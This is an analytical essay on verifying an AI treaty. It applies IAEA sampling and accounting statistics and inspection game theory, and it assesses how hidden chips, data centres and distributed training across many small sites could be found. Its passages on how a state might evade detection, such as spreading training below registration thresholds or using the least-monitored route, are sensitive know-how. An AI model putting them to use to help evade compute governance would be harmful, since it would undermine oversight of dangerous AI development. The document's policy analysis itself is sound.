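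A target of 20% may look careless, but high detection probabilities are expensive. When inspectors check a sample of containers, the IAEA uses this formula for the sample size:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of containers, β the chance of missing the violation that the agency will accept, and D the smallest number of containers that a violator would have to tamper with to get a significant quantity. The same formula could apply to partial re-execution under an AI treaty. Suppose an operator declares a computation in 1,000 segments, and a meaningful violation would require falsifying at least ten of them. The verifier would have to rerun 23 segments for a 20% chance of picking a false one, 67 for a 50% chance and 206 for a 90% chance. If a single false segment were enough, a 90% chance would require 900. Sampling therefore works well when a violator has to spread the cheating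 over many items and badly when one item will do.

The formula also assumes that an inspector who picks a falsified item will recognize it. The IAEA notes that its actual detection probability can be lower than the target for this reason. If a verifier has a 90% chance of picking a false segment and an 80% chance of noticing that it is false, it detects the violation 72% of the time.

An agency can't determine from statistics what size of violation to look for. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a weapon needs between 1 and 6 kilograms of plutonium, depending on the builder's skill and the size of the explosion. If those estimates are right, a regime that reliably detects the loss of 8 kilograms could still miss the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

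AI treaties have no agreed significant quantity. Under a cap of 10²⁵ operations, an obvious candidate is the computing needed to reach the cap, which about 800 H100s can do in a year at 40% of peak speed. The time limit would follow from how quickly a violator could finish the run. With 10,000 chips that is about a month, the same as for plutonium. But better algorithms would keep reducing the computing that a dangerous model needs, a kind of progress that does not affect the eight kilograms set for plutonium.

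### The limit of material accounting

Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel and extract the plutonium, which moves through the plant as liquid and powder. Measuring it is much harder than counting sealed containers. Inspectors and operators calculate the "material unaccounted for", which is the amount present at the start of a period, plus what came in, minus what went out, minus what is present at the end. Every term contains some measurement error, so the IAEA expects a result other than zero even when nobody has taken anything. It puts the expected error for a plutonium reprocessing plant at 1%.

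From this error one can work out the smallest loss that the balance will reliably reveal:

E = 3.29 × δ × A

where δ is the relative error and A the amount of material processed between one full inventory and the next. The number 3.29 is twice 1.645. To limit false alarms to 5%, the threshold has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above zero. For 95% of readings to exceed that threshold when material really is missing, the loss has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations above it.

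Lyman cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. With a 1% measurement error and one inventory a year, the smallest reliably detectable loss was 246 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure. That figure implies that about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium would pass through the plant in a year, so the standard deviation of the measurement error would be about 75 kilograms. If the alarm threshold were set to give a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing was missing, a loss of 8 kilograms, enough for one bomb, would raise the chance of an alarm to only about 6%.

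Lyman opposes this kind of plant and also co-wrote the 2014 paper, so the two papers are not independent sources. But the 1% figure comes from the IAEA, whose glossary still gave it in 2022. Kuperman and colleagues report that the IAEA acknowledged it could not meet the 90 to 95% goal for a single significant quantity, and adopted the detectable loss E as a more relaxed target. Lyman says the agency had apparently stopped using that target by 1991. He suspects that one effect was to conceal how little the accounts could detect.

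An accident at Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, gives some idea of how well accounting works in practice. A pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium, more than twenty significant quantities. Lyman credits the accounting staff with noticing before any safety instrument did, but they noticed about eight months after the leak began, and it took another month to establish the cause. That is far too slow for a one-month target.

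Miller proposed balancing the accounts more often. Less material passes through the plant in a week than in a year, so a 1% error amounts to fewer kilograms, and he showed that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kilograms. Kuperman and colleagues object that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators would have to estimate much of the material while it is still in the pipes. Testing more often also produces more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, weekly tests would raise at least one false alarm in 93% of years. Inspectors can avoid some measurements by using seals and cameras to show that nobody has opened a tank, but many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves and pumps for this.

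The IAEA also considers that an operator might remove material, keep truthful records, and count on measurement error to hide the loss. Worse measurements make the loss harder to detect, so a dishonest operator has a reason to keep them bad. The IAEA can therefore treat an operator's failure to meet agreed measurement standards as an anomaly in itself.

### Five million chips

The same formula applies to AI chips. Suppose treaty parties own 5 million H100-equivalents and the verifier's estimate of what those chips are doing has an error of 1%. The smallest diversion the verifier could detect with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate is 3.29 × 0.01 × 5,000,000, or about 165,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in less than two days. A shortfall of 1.5%, the share of existing chips that Plan A expects searchers to miss, would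 set off the alarm less than half the time. To detect the diversion of 10,000 chips, the verifier would need an error of no more than 0.06%.

This comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because chips are separate objects that inspectors can count. Where a nuclear site holds only countable items, the IAEA expects the accounts to balance exactly and investigates any difference. Inspectors who count the chips in a declared hall could meet the same standard. The 1% figure applies when someone has to estimate a quantity, such as how many chips factories made before the treaty, how many have since broken down, or how many operations the declared chips performed. Computing time in particular is like plutonium in solution, which has to be measured because it can't be counted item by item.

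The smallest diversion the verifier can detect depends heavily on whether errors at different sites are related. Suppose the 5 million chips are spread over 500 sites of 10,000 each, and the verifier measures computing at each site with a 1% error. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel when the verifier adds up the sites, and the error in the total falls to about 0.045%. The smallest detectable diversion across all sites is then about 7,400 chips' worth of computing. If every site uses the same model of meter with the same calibration fault, the errors don't cancel and the figure stays at 165,000. Using meters of different designs from different makers would therefore be worth some extra cost.

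### A violator who chooses

The calculations so far assume that violations occur at random, like defects in a factory. But a state that breaks a treaty chooses the method, place and time, and it will have studied the checks first. This makes measured detection rates less trustworthy, because a test that catches 90% of violations in a trial with cooperative operators could do far worse against people who know how it works. In MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that telling one kind of AI work from another by outside measures such as power use is likely to be difficult against a well-resourced state. They think it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples to learn from.

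Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s. In the RAND memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) analyzed an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are things to inspect, such as output under a limit on military production or earth tremors under a ban on nuclear tests.

In a very small version of the problem, an inspector has one inspection to use over two months, and the inspected party can violate the treaty in one of them. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if none takes place. If the inspector always comes in the same month, the party can safely cheat in the other. Choosing at random with a one in three chance of coming in the first month works better than a coin toss, because the party can see whether the inspection has already happened. Once it has, the party can cheat in the second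 month without risk, whereas an inspection still in reserve deters it. At one in three, the party does equally well whether it cheats in the first month or waits. The inspector's average score is then −1/3, compared with −1/2 for a coin toss if the party waits to see whether the inspection comes in the first month.

A party's choice of how to violate the treaty works the same way. Suppose it could get a prohibited model through a secret run at a declared data centre, a falsified report of a declared run, or a hidden site, and that the verifier would detect these with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 20%. The average is 67%, but a party that knows the figures will use the hidden site and face a 20% chance of detection. Perfect monitoring of declared data centres would not change that. The verifier would do better with a 50% chance of detection on every route, although the average would be lower.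 The routes also differ in what they yield. A hidden site may be much smaller than a declared one, so the verifier can tolerate a weaker check there if a violation of that size would do less harm.

How a verifier should divide its effort depends on how much each additional inspection achieves. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, a study prompted by the IAEA's work, considers an inspector with limited resources and two parties to watch. Suppose ten weeks of inspecting one party would catch a violation 90% of the time. If five weeks would catch it 70% of the time, the inspector should spend five weeks on each party. If five weeks would catch it only 20% of the time, because a half-finished audit reveals little, the inspector should choose one party at random and spend all ten weeks there. Each party then has a 50% chance of being inspected, so a violation by either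 would be caught 45% of the time, compared with 20% under an even split.

This second case probably fits parts of AI verification, since a violator can hide evidence in the other half of a data centre's records if a verifier checks only half of them. The verifier might then do better by auditing a few randomly chosen sites in full than by inspecting every site lightly.

### Announcing an inspection policy

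The purpose of inspection is mainly to prevent violations. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the ideal scheme as one that induces the inspected party to act legally, on the assumption that any violation would be a deliberate strategy. Say that a party gains G from a violation that escapes detection and loses L from one that the verifier catches. It does better to comply when

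d × L > (1 − d) × G

where d is again the detection probability. If the penalty is four times the gain, any detection probability above 20% is enough. If the penalty only equals the gain, the verifier needs more than 50%. The IAEA's low setting of 20% is therefore not absurd, provided that the consequences of detection are severe.

An inspector can gain by announcing an inspection policy. Suppose that inspections are expensive but always reveal a violation, and that the penalty is four times the gain from cheating. If neither side commits to anything, complete compliance can't last, because an inspector who expected a party to comply would save money by not inspecting, and the party would then cheat. The two sides settle into a pattern in which the inspector comes 20% of the time and the party cheats just often enough to make inspections worthwhile. If an inspection costs a twentieth of the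 harm it averts when it catches a violation, the party cheats in one period out of twenty. If the inspector instead announces, and credibly commits to, a 21% chance of inspection in every period, the party expects to lose by cheating and so complies. The extra inspections needed to prevent the violations add almost nothing to the inspector's costs.

The mathematician Michael Maschler brought this idea into the study of inspections in the 1960s. In their survey of the field, *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) call it inspector leadership and say that it applies naturally to inspections. Their general model extends the statistical test of the earlier examples by assuming that the inspected party reacts to it.

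The inspector announces the probability of an inspection but keeps the dates secret. IAEA practice partly follows this approach. The agency's rules provide for short-notice inspections on randomly chosen days, and operators at some plants must submit their operating data in near real time, before they know whether inspectors will check it.

The commitment has to be believable. A government that pays for inspections year after year and finds nothing will be tempted to cut them, even though inspections that successfully deter violations also find nothing. In a generalization of Dresher's game, von Stengel finds that a committed inspector can induce legal behaviour as long as inspections remain. This is a problem for fixed quotas. If a treaty allowed three challenge inspections a year, it would no longer deter a party that had already received all three by June. If the parties drew the number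 by lot and kept it secret, nobody could be sure that no inspections remained.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish compliance. If every alarm brings the same penalty, a party that complies still suffers it with probability f, and complying pays only when

(d − f) × L > (1 − d) × G

Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. With 50% detection and no false alarms, the penalty only has to exceed the gain. With 50% detection and 40% false alarms, it has to be more than five times the gain, because an honest party can expect to be penalized nearly as often as a dishonest one. At the plutonium plant, the accounts raise an alarm 6% of the time when a bomb's worth is missing and 5% of the time when nothing is. If accounting were the only check, the penalty there would have to be nearly 80 times the gain.

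Frequent false alarms also make people stop responding. Kuperman and colleagues warn, based on past experience, that operators who face too many false alarms may ignore them or even switch off the detection system, so an attempt to raise the detection probability ends up lowering it. Governments might react similarly. In the example with 1,000 sites, an alarm from the power check alone has a 3.5% chance of being true, and few states would impose sanctions on that basis. A violator who understood this would have little to fear from the power check, despite its 90% detection rate, unless a second check followed.

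## Can hidden chips and data centres be found?

In the last section's example, the cheating party's best option was a hidden site because the verifier had only a 20% chance of finding it. That number was invented, and nobody has measured the real one, which must depend heavily on the site's size. A hundred thousand chips in one place are hard to conceal, while sixteen in a university basement produce almost no signs that can be detected from outside. The dispute is mostly about sites between those sizes, and about how much a party could achieve with chips scattered in groups too small to notice.

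### Satellites, heat and electricity

The largest AI data centres are easy to recognise from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the features visible in daylight pictures with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. The main hall is usually the biggest building in the area, with a flat and often pale roof. Backup generators stand beside it in regular rows, and there may be cooling towers with fans several feet across and a substation with transformers. Pictures taken months apart show how fast construction is progressing.

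The study applies this to Khazna's data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and to xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The images did not always match what the companies had announced, so the study advises against relying on official timelines, permits or company publications alone. This is useful evidence that satellites can check a declaration, but weaker evidence that they can find undeclared sites, because the analysts knew where both data centres were. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, imaging all of China once would cost roughly $140 million, though the larger powers have their own satellites.

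Some other buildings look like data centres. A hall of the right size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some data centres lack the usual features. In hot countries the substation may be indoors, and the power plant may be many kilometres away.

The more serious limitation is that the study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and not look distinctive. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 50-megawatt site could hold about 35,000 of them. At 40% of peak speed, they would complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about eight days. A site slightly too small for this kind of analysis could therefore still break a cap set at that level within two weeks.

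Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on computing and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a building, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites can't see chips inside a building, but thinks analysts can still roughly estimate a site's capacity. These views can both be right, because a rough estimate is enough to decide which buildings to inspect but too imprecise to show that a few thousand chips are missing.

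The research organisation Epoch AI has done much of the public mapping. Its Frontier Data Centers Hub tracks large American sites using satellite images, permits and other open records. A covert project would not leave such accessible records. Epoch also keeps a broader dataset of computing clusters around the world, which it estimated to cover 10 to 20% of total computing power as of early 2025. Coverage was particularly poor for Chinese companies. It was also under 4% for Google's own chips and about 2% for the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. An intelligence agency would presumably find more than a small team working from public sources, but outsiders don't know how much more.

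Heat and electricity use give further clues. Nearly all the power a data centre consumes turns into heat, which a thermal camera can detect from above, and utility records show a large load running day and night. But aluminium smelters, bitcoin mines and ordinary cloud data centres have much the same profile. The records also come from the country under suspicion, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

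Even good records would not help find small sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers a verifier who monitors internet traffic, power and water use, satellite images and thermal radiation. He concludes that heat and electricity use would not reveal clusters below the size that treaty drafts require owners to register. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as a car charger. Monitoring from outside therefore limits the size of each hidden site but does little to limit the number of sites.

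### From the factory to the server hall

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because the supply chain has so few producers. More importantly for the question of hidden sites, tracking lets inspectors work out how many chips they haven't found, whereas they can't know how many buildings a search has missed. If factories have made 5 million chips and inspectors have found 4.9 million, 100,000 are unaccounted for.

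Getting such a total is hard because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and several resellers before anyone uses it. American rules already require exporters to trace end users down this chain. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, finds that enforcement gaps remain and calls for stricter checks on intermediaries. Its examples come from Chinese universities that sought AI servers. Minzu University awarded a contract that included a facial recognition server as part of a "smart classroom" project. Another university has supplied a marine design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer. A sales record that correctly named the university would not show the facial recognition use in the first case or the defence link in the second.

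Comparing a company's chip imports with its inventory can reveal that chips are missing, but not where they went. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites came to about 86,000. Smugglers may have taken the missing 50,000 to China, but the chips could also have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch acknowledges that possibly none were smuggled.

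An on-site visit doesn't necessarily settle whether chips have been diverted. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the customer had installed the servers properly. Epoch still lists the order's 2,400 chips among apparent diversions. The visit was a poor test of what treaty inspectors could do, since its purpose was to check the installation.

Errors in counting chips can be larger than the number smuggled. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a residual category in its estimates of who owns the world's AI hardware. The correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, which is more than Epoch's central estimate of everything smuggled to China up to the end of 2025. A treaty body working from the manufacturers' confidential records should make fewer such mistakes, but chips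 can still be counted twice or left out of the records each time they change hands.

Customs records can also help detect smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Trading partners' figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third port or customs officers classifying them differently. The gap is still a good reason to investigate, but it can be seen only because China published its import figures.

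The rapid growth in chip sales helps inspectors account for chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, roughly 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old, so its sales records are recent. If a treaty let chip production continue under control, old untracked chips would soon make up a small share of total computing power, but under a halt that also stopped production, their share would stay the same.

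### Asking a chip where it is

A chip could also report its location. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reports that a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location verification for advanced chips.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the server receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is in the right region, while a slow one proves very little because a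 congested line may have delayed it.

The method assumes that the chip has the feature, that the key never leaves the chip, and that someone connects the chip to the network. A chip stops responding if a covert project keeps it offline, but also if it breaks down or is stored as a spare. If 1% of 5 million chips stopped responding each year because of breakdowns or storage, inspectors would have to look for 50,000 chips in person.

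### People who know

A hidden data centre needs people to build and run it, and any of them might reveal it. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offers rewards and legal protection to researchers who report secret projects. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a violator with chips at many sites could never be sure that every technician who visited them would stay silent.

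The strength of this argument depends on how many insiders a project has and how likely each is to inform the verifier. If each insider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of informing in a given year, and they decide independently, a project with 1,000 insiders has about a 63% chance of exposure within the year, and one with 100 insiders has about a 10% chance. If careful selection of staff lowers each insider's chance to 1 in 10,000, the chance of exposure for the larger project also falls to about 10%. Nobody knows the rate for a secret AI project in an authoritarian country. The number of insiders is also uncertain, since a technician who installs servers may not know what they are for.

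Interviewers can also mistake innocent secrecy for a sign of a violation. A treaty might permit some military computing, and the engineers who do that work would be evasive with foreign interviewers even if they had no part in a violation. Informants can be mistaken or have a grudge, as governments learned from past searches for hidden weapons. In the later years of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a managed slowdown, better technology helps, including reliable lie detectors, which do not exist yet.

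The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. But an agency may be unwilling to show other states how it got its information. Challenge inspections could avoid this problem. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could inspect a site that either of them suspects, or choose sites at random. The agency supplies only an address, and the inspectors gather evidence that everyone can examine. An alarm at a suspected site is also more likely to be correct than one from a routine sweep, because of the base rates discussed earlier.

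### How many chips have already leaked

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether a government can keep track of AI chips, and the results are not encouraging. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's AI computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

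Epoch estimates this figure in two ways. The first starts with chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe diversions totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of this comes from two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees at the server manufacturer Supermicro whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. Epoch lowers this total because many of the allegations are unproven and some chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to allow for undiscovered smuggling.

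The estimated total depends most on the share of diverted chips that investigators have detected. Epoch assumes a share between 10% and 80%, with a central value of 25%, though a note to the same report gives the range as 10% to 60%. A 10% detection rate implies a total eight times as large as an 80% rate. Epoch bases its central value partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since there is no direct evidence for chips. It also points out that detection is easier than interception, because authorities who catch a regular smuggler can often reconstruct earlier shipments. Those reconstructions help in estimating the total, but they may come too late for a verifier to stop a training run.

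The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by what each is likely to sell. Epoch follows earlier work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another American think tank, whose researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS, 2025). The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

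The first method gives a central estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI combines them by averaging random draws from each, which makes the final range narrower than either range alone. This is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had earlier estimated 452,000. Because it built on the think tank's work, as Epoch did in part, the agreement among the three is weaker support than it appears.

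How far this evidence applies to a treaty is debatable. Under export controls, Chinese buyers break no Chinese law, and no foreign inspector may enter the buildings where the chips end up. A treaty would change both, which should make hiding chips harder. But journalists find today's black-market sellers through their advertisements. A government hiding chips for its own use would not post listings online, so half of Epoch's method would not work against it.

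### What a hidden project could do

Plan A accepts that some chips would escape detection. Its analysis of covert projects, as quoted in public discussion of the plan, estimates that a competent Chinese effort beginning a year before the deal could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Scott Alexander took from the plan the claim that searchers could trace 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave 1.5% untraced, which is near the pessimistic end of the range.

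These are large numbers in absolute terms. The plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced to the public in July 2026, projects about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029. The range is then 200,000 to 2.8 million hidden H100-equivalents, and the analysis's central estimate is 1.5 million. That is more than twice as many as Epoch estimates smugglers brought into China up to 2025.

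The estimate assumes that American officials trace chips competently and that China begins diverting them only a year before the deal, although a state that expected a treaty might start earlier. Because detection requires "unambiguous evidence", a demanding standard, the figure also includes chips that the United States might strongly suspect were missing. This makes hiding look easier than it would be, as does ignoring the possibility that inspectors find more chips after the deal begins.

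The plan's confidence is based on how much less computing power a covert project would have than the declared projects. Its main scenario gives the covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 1/200 of the roughly 100 million that the rest of the world uses for AI research. The fraction would be 1/67 under the central estimate of 1.5 million, and 1/36 under the upper estimate. The main scenario is therefore considerably more favourable to the verifier than the central estimate, perhaps because it allows for later discoveries. Even 1/36 is a severe handicap while everyone else keeps working. To preserve this handicap, the plan lets declared projects progress mainly by adding chips and restricts algorithmic improvements, because a hidden project could copy better algorithms but not the extra chips.

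The scenario gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that China would not think the attempt worthwhile. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might try anyway, because signing would slow the Americans down and so benefit China even if its secret project failed. The criticism is fair, since a small chance of winning does not deter a party that has little to lose by trying. The deal would also need a high enough chance of detection, and a large enough penalty, to outweigh what the party gains from the attempt.

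Rodriguez and Cox summarize the plan as saying that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. This counts strongly against a covert project that starts by removing chips from those sites after inspectors have listed them, but less against one using chips that never arrived there. A project with half a million H100s would also need about 700 megawatts. Even if newer chips cut that by two-thirds, a single site would be far above the size at which satellite analysts start to look. A project on this scale must either risk being noticed or divide its chips among many sites.

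### Training at many small sites

Until recently, dividing the chips among separate sites would have made them nearly useless for training a large model. In ordinary training, each chip works on its own part of a batch of data, then exchanges corrections with the others before any of them starts the next batch. These exchanges happen many times a minute, over connections that carry 400 gigabits per second or more.

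Newer methods reduce how much data the sites must exchange. In one family, called DiLoCo, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it separately for a number of steps. The sites then send each other a compressed summary of how their copies have changed, average the changes and continue from the result. In theory, a connection of less than 100 megabits per second is enough, a speed many homes have. Training is less efficient, however, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging them loses some of what each has learned.

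Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator to estimate how much is lost. He assumed home-quality internet connections, a two-year limit and no more than 16 H100-equivalents at each site, the most that the institute's draft treaty lets anyone own without registering. From the operations that the chips perform, the simulator deducts some for poor coordination between sites and some for inefficient model size. A small site has too little memory for a large model, so the project trains a small one for much longer than is efficient. The final column of the table shows how much computing a well-designed run in an ordinary data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

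| Training compute after the first deduction | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in an ordinary data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that developers could evade every compute threshold now in law or under discussion, including the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and the 10²⁶ in California's law on frontier models. The last column suggests less cause for alarm about the largest runs, because scattered training gets past the legal threshold more easily than it produces a frontier model. The 10²⁶ project costs more than 120 times as much as the 10²⁵ project, but its model is worth only about three times as much computing.

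The smallest banned runs would be harder to detect. The institute's draft would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, and in the simulation two sites are enough to exceed that limit. Two sites need few staff and little electricity, so almost none of the methods described above would find them. At present the violator would gain little, because anyone can already download DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. But as algorithms improve, the same two sites would become more dangerous each year.

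The simulator extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has attempted, and its largest deduction, for the drift between copies, ranges from 10% to 85% in the runs that Rahman models. He says he has generally assumed worse performance beyond the tested range, and one later result supports that. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, compressed their exchanges by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, when the simulator had assumed a factor of 16. Rahman then raised his figure to 150. But Covenant-72B is small by current standards, and its success is weak evidence about a run across thousands of sites.

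### The 1,280-gigabyte rule

The simulation led the institute to change its draft. The original threshold of 16 H100s measured only computing speed. The draft already banned training across many small sites, because it counted chips as one cluster if fast connections joined them or if they worked together over a network. But MIRI explains that this ban was hard to enforce, because if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny any connection to the others.

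Under the new definition, a cluster must also be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. The old rule assumed that a cluster's speed was a good measure of its usefulness. Some older chips have as much memory as an H100 but are much slower, so an owner could collect about 50 of them without reaching the old limit, compared with 16 under the new one. MIRI says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and means the training would need five times as many sites.

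That benefit depends on the size of the run. In Rahman's results, the cheapest arrangements for the smallest and largest runs in the table already fit within 1,280 gigabytes, so the new rule would leave their cost unchanged. It would affect mid-sized runs, whose cheapest arrangements depended on memory-rich chips.

MIRI also argues that so many sites would be hard to keep secret. It describes tens of thousands, each with technicians coming and going, and considers it highly unlikely that such an operation would escape notice. Rahman's paper, published a month later, gives figures between two and 4,706 sites. The revision of the simulator may explain part of the difference. The secrecy argument is convincing for a project with thousands of sites but weak for one with a few dozen.

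### Where to draw the line

A treaty could lower the registration threshold further, which would force a violator to spread the same chips across more sites. Hiding 10,000 H100s takes ten sites under a threshold of 1,000 chips and 625 under a threshold of 16. If each site has an independent 1% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that inspectors find at least one rises from about 10% to 99.8%.

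Even after finding a small cluster, Rahman warns, a regulator might be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger operation. A lower threshold also covers more small clusters that aren't part of anything larger. The real numbers are unknown, but suppose 500 organisations own clusters above 1,000 chips and 20,000 own clusters above 16. If 2% of owners fail to register through ignorance or carelessness, 10 would break the rules by accident under the higher threshold and 400 under the lower one. Each of the 400 would have technically violated the treaty, and each would look from outside like part of a hidden network.

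The memory rule adds to this group. A university laboratory with 17 older chips of 80 gigabytes each would now have to register, although it has only about a third of the computing speed that the original text allowed. MIRI's drafters wanted a limit that ordinary individuals would never break by accident. They probably succeeded, but universities and small companies could still break it by accident.

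Treaty drafters can ease the trade-off by changing what happens after a discovery. An owner who registers late could get a grace period, and inspectors could ask to see the traffic records of a small unregistered cluster before anyone accuses its government of cheating. This makes a low threshold tolerable for honest owners. It also gives a violator an excuse and some time, which is a serious drawback if the prohibited run is nearly finished.

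### Trials that would measure the search

Much of this disagreement is about measurable quantities. In the simplest test, investigators would pick 1,000 serial numbers at random from the manufacturers' records and try to find the chips. If they found 985, the share of traceable chips would be between about 97.5% and 99.1%, with 95% confidence. That would be some evidence for Plan A's figure of 98.5%, though the investigators would still have to establish how many of the missing 15 had been scrapped. They could run this test without a treaty, but they would need the cooperation of the chip companies and their customers.

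Better data on smuggling could narrow Epoch AI's range. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of the next catch is marked. Investigators could estimate the number of smuggled chips in the same way from Epoch's two lists, of chips that left the supply chain and chips on sale in China, but Epoch cannot currently tell how far the lists overlap. If half the chips seen on the Chinese market were also on the list of known diversions, that list would contain about half of all smuggled chips, and the total would be around 560,000 H100-equivalents. If only a tenth were on it, the total would be 2.8 million. The method would probably underestimate the total, because the biggest smugglers attract both prosecutors and journalists, which makes their chips more likely to appear on both lists.

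Neither test involves an opponent trying to hide from inspectors. For that, one team would have to hide clusters of various sizes while another looked for them without knowing how many there were. The organisers should include some owners who had simply forgotten to register, so that the trial measured false alarms as well as misses. They should also record how long each discovery took, since a cluster found after two years may have finished its work. The trial would need a fairly large number of clusters, because even if the searchers found all of 30, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%.

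A company that hides thirty clusters as an exercise is also a much weaker opponent than a government, which can control its own customs service, electricity records and police. The success rate in the exercise would therefore be the most that inspectors could expect in a real search. A trial in which an intelligence agency hid the clusters would be harder and more informative.

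## Can known data centres be shown not to run prohibited training?

Once inspectors have found a data centre and counted its chips, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. The hardware alone doesn't show this, and operators won't hand their code, data and models to a rival. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to detect prohibited training while revealing as little else as possible.

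### Sampling chips for traces of training

Much of this work builds on Shavit (2023), who proposed that AI chips should keep records of their own activity. At random moments, built-in software would pause the chip and copy the piece of the model in its memory. The operator would keep the copy, and the chip would store a hash of it, a short code calculated from the data. Nobody can work out the data from the hash, but any later change to the copy would produce a different hash. Inspectors would read the hashes on a random sample of chips and ask the operator for a record of the training that led to each hash.

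A large run occupies many chips, and inspectors need to catch only one of them. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect in each round is

s = (m / T) × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − k × (1 − e^(−f × m)))

where m is the number of days between rounds, T the length of the run in days, p the chance of catching it that the verifier wants, and f the number of copies a chip makes per day. The share of the operator's chips that the run occupies is k = H / (a × T × C), where H is the number of operations in the run, a the operations one chip performs in a day and C the number of chips.

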